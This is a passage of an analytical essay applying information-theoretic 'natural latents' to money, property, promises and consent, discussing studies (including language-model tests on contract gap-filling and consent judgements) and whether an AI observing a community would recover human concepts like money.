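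The third experiment separated use from recognition, both of which the word "role" can cover. Its 198 participants rated eight objects, which differed in whether people had originally made them as money, whether people now used them as payment, and whether local norms and the government recognised them as payment. One object was a 500-dollar bill with William McKinley's portrait, made as money in the past but no longer used or recognised. Recognition raised the ratings most, by about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for use and 1.1 for history. The object with only recognition scored 3.86, above the midpoint of 3.5, while the one with only use scored 3.17 and the one with only history 3.07. Any two of the three factors together were enough to raise an object above the midpoint.

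This bears on the disagreement between Searle and Guala over cigarettes in hyperinflation. On average, participants leaned towards Searle, who holds that money depends on recognition, but 42% fell into a group that treated use as sufficient, as Guala does. In Mogadishu in April 2026, the mayor recognised the shilling but the traders didn't. The experiment can't settle what would happen in a case like this, because it always changed the government's position and local norms together.

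The word "money" therefore covers at least two latents with different observables. One is the role an object has in a community now, which an observer can learn from what traders do. The other is whether people made the object to be currency, which an observer can often learn from its material, portrait or serial number. The role is redundant only within a community, but people far outside it can recognise the coin's purpose, as archaeologists do with Roman coins. An observer who learned the concept from how people use the word, without noticing this difference, would blend the two and predict badly what a shop in post-America will accept.

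### Is money in general a convention?

Mäki draws a different distinction, between money in general, particular currencies such as the euro, and particular items such as the coin in his pocket. In his view, money in general is a bundle of powers, such as the power to pay for things, store value and measure prices. Markets, contracts, taxes and banks together sustain these powers. A convention must be something that could have been otherwise, and much about a currency could have been. For example, the Dutch used to have denominations of 2.5 and 25 guilders and now have 2 and 20 euros. But nothing could be money if it couldn't be used as a means of payment. Mäki concludes that Lewis's analysis fits currencies quite well but doesn't fit money in general at all.

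The argument from necessity is weaker than it seems, because any convention looks necessary when we describe it by the job it does. A rule about which side of the road to use, for example, must tell drivers which side to use, or it wouldn't be such a rule. A better argument that money in general isn't conventional would show that a society has no other way of doing the job money does.

Kocherlakota's theorem describes another way, in which everyone remembers who has done what for whom. Thirty neighbours might manage this, but a city of strangers would need written records. So whether having money at all is a convention probably depends on the society's size and how well it keeps records.

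Mäki's second, stronger argument is that people can lose faith in a currency, but it is hard to imagine them losing faith in money itself while they still have markets, debts and taxes. In Mogadishu, for example, when traders gave up on the shilling, they switched to dollars, and barter didn't take over.

These levels also differ in where an observer can learn about them. An observer could learn from almost any market town in the world that something serves as money. They could learn which currency it is, such as shells in Aston or beads in Barford, only from a town where people use that currency.

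### Possession and title

Ownership is different, because watching someone use a thing doesn't show whether she owns it. Suppose a stranger sees Ana mowing her lawn. He can tell, as any passerby could, that she has possession of the house, meaning that she physically controls it. But tenants and house-sitters mow lawns too. If two thirds of households in the town own their homes, and tenants mow as often as owners, then watching Ana mow, even every Saturday for a year, leaves him with all of his original 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether she is an owner.

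Title, the legal right to the house, leaves fewer traces than possession. The land registry records Ana's title, and her lender and solicitor know about it, but most of her neighbours have only heard her say she owns the house.

In everyday life, people rarely need to know who owns a particular thing. In *The Idea of Property in Law* (1997), James Penner observed that someone walking through a car park only has to know that the cars aren't his, and leave them alone. This knowledge is extremely redundant, because almost everyone in town has it about almost every car and house. Details such as who owns a car and whether she has borrowed against it matter to a handful of people, who are usually prepared to look them up.

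The fact that a house belongs to somebody is close to a natural latent over the whole town, but the fact that it belongs to Ana can be redundant only over a small set of people and documents. When those documents agree, it is often because somebody copied them all from the same source.

### Are copies enough?

If Ana's bank, the tax office and a prospective buyer all copied their information from the land register, there seems to be only one record of her ownership, not four.

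The definition of redundancy doesn't make this distinction, because an observer can learn as much from a photocopy as from the original. Alice's green lines, for instance, were in Bob's picture only because she had sent him a copy. But we have to be careful about *which* latent the copies reveal.

Suppose the house was sold either to Ana or to Carl, with even odds, and the registry clerk enters the wrong buyer one time in a hundred. The bank and the tax office then copy the entry exactly. Either copy reveals the entry with certainty, and given the entry nothing is left to correlate, so the entry is an exact natural latent over the copies. The real buyer is not. Either copy leaves

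$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty about who bought the house, and so would a thousand copies, because they would all repeat the clerk's mistake. Mediation fails as well, as it did for the magistrate who always followed the police officer. Two witnesses who were each right 99 times in 100, and who made their mistakes independently, would do far better. If they agreed, the odds that they were right would be 9,801 to 1.

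How much this matters depends on the legal effect of a register entry. In England and Wales, registration gives the new owner legal title even if the transfer behind it was defective, although a court or the registrar can correct the register later. A copy of the register therefore shows who holds legal title. In most of the United States, a county office files deeds without guaranteeing that they are valid, and a forged deed transfers nothing even after the office has filed it. Copies of those records show which deeds were filed but not necessarily who holds title, so buyers take out insurance in case the two differ.

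Copies can also outlast the original. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed Cook County's official land records, but employees of private title firms saved some of their own summaries of them. The next year Illinois passed a law that let courts use such summaries as evidence of ownership. Although the summaries all came from a single source, they were enough to restore much of it after it burned. The Somali shilling remained money after looters wrecked the central bank in Mogadishu, without any records being restored, because what made it money was not kept in the bank.

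Modern money has become more like property recorded in a register. About 87% of Somalis use mobile money, according to figures in Garowe Online. Any shopkeeper can recognise a banknote by looking at it, but a phone balance is an entry in a company's database, and the shopkeeper relies on a message from the company. Anyone in the market can still confirm that mobile dollars are money, but how many a given customer has is now recorded like title to a house, in one authoritative record and a few copies. In Kocherlakota's terms, the company has replaced some of the notes with memory.

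### Why property comes in standard forms

A register helps only if the people who consult it can understand it. In *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000), Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith use this as their main explanation for why two people can put almost anything into a contract but can't invent new kinds of ownership. People have to choose from a short list, which in English-speaking countries includes outright ownership, leases, life interests and a few kinds of co-ownership. Lawyers call this restriction the *numerus clausus*, or closed number, principle.

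Merrill and Smith give the example of a man who wants to sell someone the right to his watch on Mondays only. As a contract between the two of them, this is harmless. Private agreements can be as unusual as the parties wish because hardly anyone else needs to know their terms. But if the law treated the Monday right as a kind of ownership, binding everyone who later acquired the watch, then anyone shopping for a second-hand watch would have to wonder whether the seller owned it for the whole week. The two parties would get the benefits of the arrangement, while much of the burden would fall on strangers, who would have to spend time checking.

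If there are eight possible forms of ownership, a stranger who knows the list needs at most three bits to learn which one applies to a watch. If owners can write their own forms, there is no limit to how many bits the stranger might need. Standard forms put most of the information in the rule, which strangers already know, and leave little to learn about each object. Money is the extreme case, since one ten-dollar bill gives its holder the same rights as another.

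Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman disputed this explanation in *Property, Contract, and Verification* (2002). They argued that the harder problem for a stranger is verifying who holds which rights, and that the law deals with it mainly through rules about notice. On their account, an unusual right could bind strangers if they had an easy way to find out about it, such as a good register. Both theories emphasize how much effort it takes an outsider to recover the facts about ownership, and both imply that registers that are easier to use should allow more unusual rights. The covenants on new housing estates may be an example.

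### Is property itself a convention?

We have assumed so far that rules of ownership belong to communities, as the rule about shells belongs to Aston. John Locke would have disagreed. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he argued that people own their bodies and therefore their labour, and that a man who gathers acorns under an oak makes them his by gathering them, so long as he leaves enough and as good for others. This requires neither other people's consent nor a government. David Hume held that ownership depends on convention, which he compared to two men in a boat who row in time because it suits them both, without having promised each other anything.

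If Locke's rule were in force everywhere, an observer could work out who owned the acorns in any society by watching who gathered them, but if Hume is right, she also has to learn the local rule. Pufendorf's example of the hare, which belonged to the hunter in one society and to the landowner in another, supports Hume's view.

Hume also doubted that first possession could settle every case, even where people accept the rule. Two groups of Greek colonists each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The messengers raced for it, and the slower one, seeing he would lose, threw his spear into the gate before the other arrived. Hume thought the question of who took possession first had no answer.

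Game theory supports him up to a point. Suppose two animals want a resource worth $V$, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs $C$, which is more than $V$. Both follow the rule "fight for what you hold, and give way otherwise". A newcomer who breaks the rule and fights has an even chance of winning, so it can expect

$$\frac{V - C}{2} < 0,$$

which is worse than walking away with nothing. The rule therefore sustains itself. But so does its opposite, under which the newcomer always takes over and the holder always leaves. The biologist John Maynard Smith called the first strategy "bourgeois". Since either would work, respect for possession satisfies Lewis's requirement that a convention could have been otherwise.

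Nicholas Davies reported a textbook case of the bourgeois rule in 1978. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and in his experiments the resident always won. Later researchers suspected that residents won because sitting in the sun had warmed them, and warmer butterflies fly better. The opposite rule exists but is rare. When something drives the Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* out of its crevice, it may enter a neighbour's, and the neighbour runs off to find another crevice instead of defending its own.

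Young children tend to treat whoever had a thing first as its owner. Ori Friedman and Karen Neary (2008) found that preschoolers who saw two children play with a toy in turn took the first child to be its owner. Patricia Kanngiesser, Nathalia Gjersoe and Bruce Hood (2010) found that when one person made a new object from someone else's clay, preschoolers were more willing than adults to say that it now belonged to the maker, which is more like Locke's rule. But the pattern varies between cultures. Kanngiesser, Federico Rossano and Michael Tomasello (2015) found that children in a small-scale society came to rely on first possession comparatively late.

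The behavior of butterflies doesn't refute Locke, who was making a claim about what people have a right to. It does suggest that Hume's convention is less arbitrary than the choice between shells and beads. Others can easily see who held a thing first, and constantly swapping homes is exhausting for most species, so many societies could arrive at the same rule independently. A foreign observer could guess fairly safely that a woman picking up acorns will get to keep them, but not that the woman needs a signed deed to sell the oak.

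## Can a promise or an act of consent be a society's latent when only two people know of it?

Nobody keeps a register of promises, so if Ben tells Ana when they are alone that he will drive her to the airport on Friday, the only direct evidence of the promise is in their memories. Consent can leave even less evidence. For example, a patient nods to let the dentist start drilling, and a week later neither of them is certain that the patient nodded.

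The rules of promising and consenting may well be as redundant as the rules of money, since almost anyone in town could explain them to a newcomer. Promises and consent are the hard cases because so few people have any evidence about a particular promise or act of consent.

### Two memories

A natural latent needs only two observables, so two people's memories are enough in principle. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben made Ana a promise. Suppose also that Ana and Ben each misremember such things one time in twenty. Learning what either of them remembers leaves the outsider with 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the promise, while interviewing everyone else in town leaves the full 1 bit. The promise is therefore approximately redundant over Ana and Ben, but not redundant at all over any larger group.

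Mediation is harder, because Ana and Ben remember the same conversation. They both recall that it was raining and that Ben grumbled about the price of airport parking. Someone who knows only that Ben promised can still learn a lot about his memory of that evening by asking Ana about hers. The whole conversation mediates between their memories, and the promise is one part of it, just as traffic law is one part of what any thousand residents of Lyon have in common. If Ana and Ben have talked it over since, one of them may also have adopted the other's version, like the spouses in Aston.

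The philosopher E. F. Carritt described a more extreme case in 1947. Two explorers in the Arctic have enough food for only one to reach their base. One offers to stay and die if the other promises to educate his children, and nobody else will ever know about the promise. Once the first explorer is dead, only the survivor's memory of the promise remains. A single observable has no correlations for a latent to explain, so the promise is no longer a natural latent over anything. Yet most people would say the survivor still owes the children an education. If they are right, a promise can exist without being a natural latent.

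### Does a promise need a practice?

What an outsider could learn about promises also depends on what a promise is, and philosophers have disagreed about that since Hume.

Hume thought that a promise would be unintelligible without human conventions. He looked for an act of mind that the words "I promise" might express and couldn't find one. It isn't a decision, because people can change their decisions without wronging anybody. It isn't a desire, because people promise to do things they dread. It can't be the willing of an obligation either, because nobody can create a duty just by wanting it. To show what the convention achieves, he describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose part of their crop. A form of words that puts the speaker's reputation at stake solves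 their problem, provided everyone around them understands it the same way.

John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), compared promising to baseball. Anybody can swing a stick at a ball, but nobody can strike out or steal a base without a game whose rules define these acts. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood the game. In Rawls's view, a man makes the same mistake if he promises something and then asks whether keeping his word would be best on the whole. We can ask whether it is good to have the practice of promising, but its rules don't let a promisor use that test to decide whether to keep a particular promise. The same argument applies to the explorers, since the rules of promising contain no exception for promises that nobody else knows about.

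T. M. Scanlon argued in *Promises and Practices* (1990) that the wrong of breaking a promise doesn't depend on a social practice. He imagined two strangers on opposite banks of a river, with no customs in common. The first man's spear has landed near the second, and the second man's boomerang has landed near the first. The first man manages to convey that he will return the boomerang if he gets his spear back. The second throws the spear across, and the first picks it up and walks off into the woods without returning the boomerang. Scanlon thought the first man had done the same kind of wrong as someone who breaks a promise.

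Scanlon's principle applies, roughly, when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it. A must then do it unless B releases A or there is some special justification. Scanlon also requires that B know what A intends, that A know that B knows this, and that B know that A knows. These conditions resemble the common knowledge that exact redundancy produces when the observables are what two people know. On Scanlon's account, then, both parties must know of an assurance for it to bind, but nobody else has to.

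Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003) that this account is circular. The man with the spear at his feet can't be assured by the other man's duty to return the boomerang, because according to Scanlon's principle that duty arises only once the first man has been assured. Their solution combines the two theories. A social practice gives people a reason to keep their word, the listener relies on that reason, and Scanlon's principle then explains why breaking a promise wrongs the listener in particular and not just everyone who benefits from the practice.

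Scanlon could answer that the listener might rely on a weaker duty, such as the general one not to cause people losses by misleading them. However, a timely warning would satisfy that duty. If Ben calls on Wednesday to say he has changed his mind, Ana has time to book a taxi and loses nothing, but he has still broken his promise.

The philosophers mostly argued from examples of imagined strangers, but Fred Korn and Shulamit Decktor Korn described a real society in *Where People Don't Promise* (1983). They argued that Tongans had no practice of promising. Tongans told one another what they were going to do, but by the Korns' account, someone who said he would come was not obliged to come in the way he would have been if he had promised.

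If Hume and Rawls are right, promising is like the choice of shells in Aston, and its rule is redundant only within communities that have the practice. An observer would find no promises in a community without the practice.

Scanlon's principle applies wherever one person can assure another, but it doesn't by itself show that promises are redundant much more widely. It concerns what people *ought* to do, and the observer sees only what they do. If Tongans don't hold one another to such assurances, she can't recover the duty from their conduct, even if Scanlon is right that they have it. It would also have to be true that people everywhere expect others to honour assurances and resent it when they don't. The Korns' report is evidence against this, but it comes from one pair of ethnographers in one society, and people can resent things they don't complain about.

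Kolodny and Wallace's theory falls between the two. An observer would have to learn the practice locally, but the grievance of the one person who relied on somebody's word might be recognisable in many places.

### Restoring a missing term

Even a promise that only two people know about usually leaves traces. Ana hasn't booked a taxi, and Ben has turned down a shift on Friday morning. Someone familiar with promising could guess that Ben has promised to drive Ana to the airport, although the two might equally well be flying together.

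A written contract is a set of promises, and each may give evidence about the others. A high price may reflect a generous refund clause, for example. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman measured how much one can learn about a missing promise from the rest of the contract. They took three real contracts from American court filings and hid a negotiated clause in each. For each contract, they wrote a dispute that the hidden clause would settle and asked readers to choose the correct outcome from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

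The first contract was between a talent agency and a rapper about to tour Europe. In the invented dispute, the rapper slips, injures himself and cancels a show, and the question is whether he still owes the agency its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The second contract was an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, and the third was a drinks company's agreement to buy bottles.

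| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 465 lay readers recruited online | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six language models, given only the contract's title | 68% |
| The same models, given the rest of the contract | 88.3% |

A further 77 law students did slightly better than the lay readers. The lay readers' average combines results ranging from 71% on the law firm's fee to 32% on the rapper's tour.

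This is a test of redundancy inside one document. The clauses are the observables, and the deal the parties struck is the latent. The background $Z$ is what the reader already knows about commercial practice. The quantity of interest is

$$H(\text{missing clause} \mid \text{rest of the contract}, Z).$$

With four equally likely answers, a reader starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A method that picks the wrong answer with probability $e$ leaves at most $h(e) + e\log_2 3$ bits, where the second term allows for not knowing which of the other three answers is right. This limit is about 0.71 bits for the models and 1.71 for lay readers. A better reader might learn more from the same pages, so the remaining uncertainty could be lower. The missing clause is therefore partly redundant, though some readers can recover much more of it than others.

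Much of the models' success came from the background. With only the title, they did no worse on the law firm's fee or the bottles than they had with the whole contract. The full text helped on only one of the three contracts, the rapper's tour, where they fell to about the level of guessing without it. A surviving clause in that contract stated that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. This is the simplest kind of redundancy, since the parties wrote nearly the same thing twice.

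Three contracts are a very small sample, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test with the same models on 119 commercial agreements, most of them filed in 2026. The models were right 87% of the time. In a separate analysis, which relied on a model to classify the clauses, the tested models recovered 94% of the clauses that followed the usual legal or market rule but only 60% of those that departed from it. They did best on promissory notes, at 98%, and worst on clauses about who covers whose losses, at 61%.

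An outsider can therefore best recover the parts of the deal that were never very private. The content of a standard clause is close to a rule-level fact, so an outsider mostly needs to know the trade to recover it. Only the two parties know the unusual terms. The rest of the document does carry some information about those terms, since sixty per cent is still far above chance, but not enough to rely on.

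The bottle contract, for example, had an unusual term that let the manufacturer charge for unwanted bottles at either current prices or the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, a model correctly worked out that the drinks company had to pay, but it never identified the right price. In 81 of those runs, it picked the price printed in the first section of the contract.

The models also tended to get the same contracts wrong. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54 across pairs, so agreement among all six is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent judgments.

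The problem is harder when there was never a term to recover. Arbel and Hoffman point out that parties sometimes leave a question open because they know they disagree about it. A model asked to fill that gap can still predict the most likely clause, which will probably be the one similar parties would have agreed to, even though these parties didn't. So a confident prediction isn't enough to show that anybody made the promise.

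### Is consent in the mind or in the words?

In American law, consent distinguishes neighbourliness from trespass, and enforceable contracts from non-binding promises (Pozen and Levinson, 2026). But there is no settled view of what consent is.

On one view, consent is a state of mind. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander defended versions of this view in 1996. If Ana has decided to let the surgeon operate, she has consented, and the form she signs is only evidence of it. On a second view, which Alan Wertheimer defended in 2000, consent is something a person does to let another person know that they may go ahead. Other philosophers require both the state of mind and its expression. Sommers notes in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that some jurisdictions define consent as willingness and others as the expression of willingness.

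| Case | State of mind | Communication | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants the operation, but nobody asks her | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Ana signs because she is too embarrassed to refuse | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Ana doesn't want the operation and says nothing | No consent | No consent, unless silence counts as a yes | No consent |

Which observables matter depends on the theory of consent. If consent is communication, the surgeon, the nurse and the form can each reveal it, so it can be redundant over all three. If it is a state of mind, only Ana has direct access to it. The surgeon, the nurse and the form then all depend on one signal from her, just as the bank and the tax office depended on the land register they copied, and if she nodded without meaning it, they will all be wrong. If consent requires both, a missing signature is enough to show that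 there was none, but Ana could still have signed without meaning it.

Nearly all theorists add that consent must be free, competent and informed. *Not What I Agreed To* argues instead that a person who has been deceived may have given valid consent, but not to the thing that then happened. Conventions about what words mean help determine which lies have this effect. If that is right, the content of a yes that only two people heard still depends on the language of the whole community, and an outsider who knew exactly what the two had said could work out much of what the yes covered.

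### Consent after a lie

Most philosophers and many courts hold that a serious lie invalidates consent. Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans agree. In one of her scenarios, a patient called Marvin would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that the insurance won't cover it but tells him that it will, and Marvin agrees to the surgery. Participants were asked whether he consented, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The average answer was 67, and 35% of the 97 participants answered 100.

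The results were similar in other cases. The average was 82 when police lied about what they were searching a flat for, 77 when a man lied to a woman about being married before they slept together, and 73 when a seller lied to buyers about termites. The lowest scores, around 50, were for a man who lied about having HIV. Participants disapproved of the liars. They rated the married man's conduct 85 out of 100 for wrongness but still thought the woman had consented.

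Participants may have meant only that the person had said yes, so Sommers ran two further experiments to find out. In the first, a surgeon operates on a patient's foot while she is under anaesthetic for something else. Participants rated her consent at 8 out of 100 if she had refused the extra procedure, and at 42 if she had agreed because the surgeon lied about her insurance. They also thought the lying surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes than the surgeon who ignored her refusal, so they seem to have given her agreement some moral weight.

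In the second experiment, a woman called Ann agrees to sleep with a man called Kevin. Participants rated her consent at 76 on average when he had lied about being married, but at 31 when he had threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret. Another group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. Ann agreed in both cases, so participants were not simply checking whether she had agreed.

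Most people think some lies do undermine consent. In a study of 604 people, Sommers compared lies about what someone is agreeing to with lies about the benefit they want from it. In one scenario, a man buys an item only to earn reward points towards a trip to Europe, and plans to give the item away. The shop assistant lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. Participants realised the points mattered more to him, but they saw less consent when the lie was about the item. In a follow-up in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for a way to identify such lies without asking about consent. Only one of two linguistic tests of how people mentally represent an action predicted their judgements of consent.

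There appear to be two latents here, as there were for the word "money". An observer could learn the official rule, that deception invalidates consent, from legal textbooks and many court decisions. She could learn the popular rule, that it often doesn't, from any large survey. One person's answer would be weak evidence of the popular rule. If two thirds of people lean one way on a question like Marvin's, a single answer leaves 0.92 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority's view. In Sommers's studies, the minority ranged from about an eighth to a half of participants. The popular rule is therefore redundant over large batches of Americans but not over individuals.

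In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated the reward-points experiment on eight language models. Each model played 202 invented people with different ages, incomes and politics, and each person faced only one of the two lies. The model played each person in a new session with no memory of the others, so it could not adjust its answers about one lie to fit its answers about the other. Both questions used a scale from 1 to 7.

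| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Was there consent? Sommers's participants | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Was there consent? Models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| How much did it matter to him? Sommers's participants | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much did it matter to him? Models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

The models reproduced the odd pattern in the human answers. On average, they rated the lie about points as more important to the customer, yet as leaving more of his consent intact. Seven of the eight models showed this difference for consent, and seven showed it for importance. But the difference in consent was only a third as large as among humans, and the models gave much lower consent ratings overall. Arbel tentatively suggests that safety training makes models strict about consent. Someone who used the models in place of a survey would learn which lie people think undermines consent more, but would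 greatly underestimate how much consent people think remains after either lie.

The models may not have inferred the pattern from how people ordinarily talk about consent. Sommers published the scenario and the result in 2020, so both may have been in the models' training data. Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing the two lies, but not from drawing on a published experiment. The weaker effect in the models is some evidence against simple recall, since a model repeating the published result might have come closer to the published numbers. A better test would use a new scenario with the same structure and try it on people and models at the same time.

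### When the record is wrong

Records of consent usually show what somebody said or signed. Depending on why people sign, the records may also show what the person was willing to accept, but in at least three common situations they don't.

Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked people about a customer who is charged $2.99 every time a company processes his payment. The company had told him, in person and in a flyer, that there would be no fee, but the fine print of the contract allowed one. Arbel reports that lay people saw more consent to the fee than legally trained people did, and thought a court more likely to enforce it. Both groups rated the fee highest for enforceability, then consent, then fairness. All eight of Arbel's models gave the same order, and five of them were closer to the lay ratings than to the lawyers'.

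The customer's and the company's copies of the contract agree perfectly, so the term about the fee is an exact natural latent over the two copies. The customer's willingness to pay the fee is not one, because he believed there was no fee. People who say he consented must mean that he agreed to the contract as a whole, whatever was in it. That is a reasonable meaning, but a thousand signed copies would not show whether any of the customers had knowingly accepted the fee.

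Pressure creates a different problem, because it makes willing and unwilling people behave alike. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) made a highly intrusive request of 209 people in a laboratory. Almost all of them handed over their phones for a search, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's research profile *Roseanna Sommers*, although far fewer people in a separate sample thought such a search reasonable. Telling participants their rights first had little effect. Sommers and Bohns suggest that judges and juries tend to underestimate the pressure people feel to comply with the police.

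Suppose that 99% of willing people and 95% of unwilling people hand over their phones, and that a particular person is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. Seeing whether she hands over her phone leaves, on average, 0.99 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about her willingness. A refusal would be informative, but hardly anyone refuses. More witnesses wouldn't help, since they would all have seen the same thing. In the extreme case, a signature made at gunpoint may look the same on paper as one made freely, and only evidence about the gun can show which it was.

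Silence is the hardest form of consent to interpret. Suppose the chair of a residents' association asks whether anyone objects to cutting down a tree. One resident hates the idea but doesn't want a row, so she says nothing, and the minutes record that everybody agreed. Anyone who was in the room can confirm that nobody spoke, so this fact is redundant over the minutes and twenty memories, but only the resident knows of her objection. With the same state of mind, she has consented if the association's rule is that silence means assent, and hasn't if the rule requires a show of hands.

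Communities often respond to such problems by making the rule depend on something outsiders can check. In 1677, England's Statute of Frauds made several sorts of promise, including contracts to sell land, unenforceable without a signed written record. One aim was to stop people from winning cases with perjured testimony about promises nobody had made. Rules that treat only an explicit yes as consent work similarly. Hume had noticed that ordinary promises also work this way, since a man who says the words and knows what they mean is bound even if he secretly intends not to keep the promise.

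Such rules make the case-level fact more redundant by basing it on what people wrote or said instead of what they had in mind. But the official fact can then differ from the one people originally cared about. Under the Statute of Frauds, a buyer who had shaken hands on the purchase of a field could lose it because the agreement wasn't signed.

As a further safeguard in medicine, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, introduced in 2008, has staff ask patients just before the anaesthetic to confirm their identity, the operation and their consent. The answer adds evidence of consent because it isn't copied from the signed form. A patient who signed without reading, or who has since changed her mind, gets another chance to say so, although one who was too embarrassed to refuse the first time may well be too embarrassed again.

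## Would an AI that observes a practice from outside recover its concepts?

Suppose an AI watches Aston through cameras and microphones but never buys anything. It tracks every hand, shell and spoken word in more detail than any resident could, but no part of its model is labelled "money". The first theorem in *Natural Latents* still applies to the AI, because the theorem sets no limit on how detailed or strange a mediating latent may be.

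Suppose an AI's latents, like the foreign geographer's model, account for all the correlation between two groups of nine residents. They then determine what the town uses as money to within about 0.009 bits, which is twice the uncertainty that remains after observing one group. The guarantee is much weaker for smaller groups, because each group reveals less.

| Residents in each group | Bits of doubt after seeing one group | Most doubt the AI's latents can leave |
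|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 9 | 0.0046 | 0.009 |

A limit of 0.94 bits is nearly useless, because there was only 1 bit of doubt to begin with. A tighter theorem could lower the limit, but not below 0.469 bits. A copy of one resident's record always mediates between that record and another's, so the AI could use such a copy as its latent, which would leave it with 0.469 bits of doubt about the money.

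Private facts are no easier to recover. An AI that explained everything Ana's and Ben's memories have in common could still have up to 0.57 bits of uncertainty about whether Ben promised.

Any correlation the AI fails to explain adds to these limits. If it overlooked the copying between spouses in Aston, that could add about 1 bit, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

### Must the AI make the same predictions as people?

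An AI with a finer model would presumably predict Aston's residents better than they predict one another, which would violate the theorem's assumption that both observers make the same predictions.

This seemed a serious problem to a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), in which Wentworth compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The commenter argued that an AI that predicts the world much better than humans must use different concepts from theirs, even if it understands humans perfectly.

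We can avoid part of this problem by applying the theorem to the AI's own predictions. Let $\Lambda'$ be the majority choice in the first group's records, which the first group determines exactly. If the AI expects the second group to show the same majority almost every time, the second group nearly determines $\Lambda'$ too, so any latent that mediates between the groups *in the AI's model* must also nearly determine $\Lambda'$. With Aston's figures, the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ is at most about 0.015 bits. This holds even if the AI disagrees with everyone in town about how often people barter, as long as it expects different groups to agree with each other.

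The AI must also be uncertain about what the residents will do. If its model is detailed enough to predict every purchase with certainty, one resident's record gives it no information about another's. No correlation is left to explain, so a constant mediates between the records. The majority choice is also a constant, so the theorem still holds, but we can't use it to determine whether the AI has any concept of money.

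The AI also has to divide the data as people do. It might instead put all the movements of hands into one observable and all the movements of shells into the other. These two have a great deal in common, including the time and place of every sale. But a latent that mediates between hands and shells needn't mediate between one group of residents and another, so the guarantee about the residents' concept would no longer apply.

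### Where in the model is the concept?

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only what information the AI's latents contain, not how the AI stores it. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, the AI's latents could determine the town's money without any part of the AI representing it.

In the discussion of his post, Wentworth gave the extreme example of an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains human concepts in a sense, because it includes simulated humans who have them. But the AI never uses those concepts in its own reasoning, so anyone who wanted to instruct it would have to do so in terms of quantum fields.

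One objector said that such an AI could surely answer questions about human concepts, such as whether a person would count something as part of "the company". Someone playing devil's advocate replied that the AI could do this without using the concepts. It could simulate what would happen after each sound it might play through its speaker, and choose the sound with the best result. The objector asked what difference lacking the concepts would make if the AI could do everything that an AI with them could do.

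Whether an AI recovers a practice's concepts may not matter to an observer who only wants correct answers, but it matters to someone who wants to find the part of the AI that represents money, for example to check whether a plan involves stealing some.

Limited memory gives an AI a reason to store the concept separately. In Aston, a copy of nine residents' records holds about 5.2 bits. One bit is the town's choice, and the rest records who bartered or made a mistake. Only the town's choice helps predict other residents, so an AI that had to save memory while predicting many groups would tend towards something like the natural latent, which leaves out the rest. The quantum-field AI has no such reason, because it can store everything.

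### Could an AI predict everything and still miss money?

Philosophers discussed such observers long before anyone proposed natural latents. In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) used Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good, to argue that economics doesn't reduce to physics. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or".

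Fodor imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until history is over and then finds a physical description that fits every monetary exchange that ever happened and nothing else. Such a description must exist if every exchange is a physical event. But it could be confirmed only by checking every case, and it still wouldn't be a law, because a law would also have to cover exchanges that could have happened but didn't.

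In the terms of the theorem, the econophysicist's list is a function from physical states to money. The conditional entropy of money given the physical state is therefore zero, whether the function takes one line or a million volumes to write down. Fodor's point about possible exchanges also applies to the list. An observer who made such a list in Mogadishu in 1990 would have included shillings and dollar bills, but not text messages from a phone company. Someone who had instead learned that money is whatever traders accept because other traders accept it would have recognised mobile dollars as money at once.

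Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes beings that need no list, an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the example, Martians far more intelligent than humans can predict what happens on Wall Street particle by particle. They can predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the phone and the vibrations of his vocal cords.

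Dennett thought the Martians could still be missing something real. The broker, or another broker, could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

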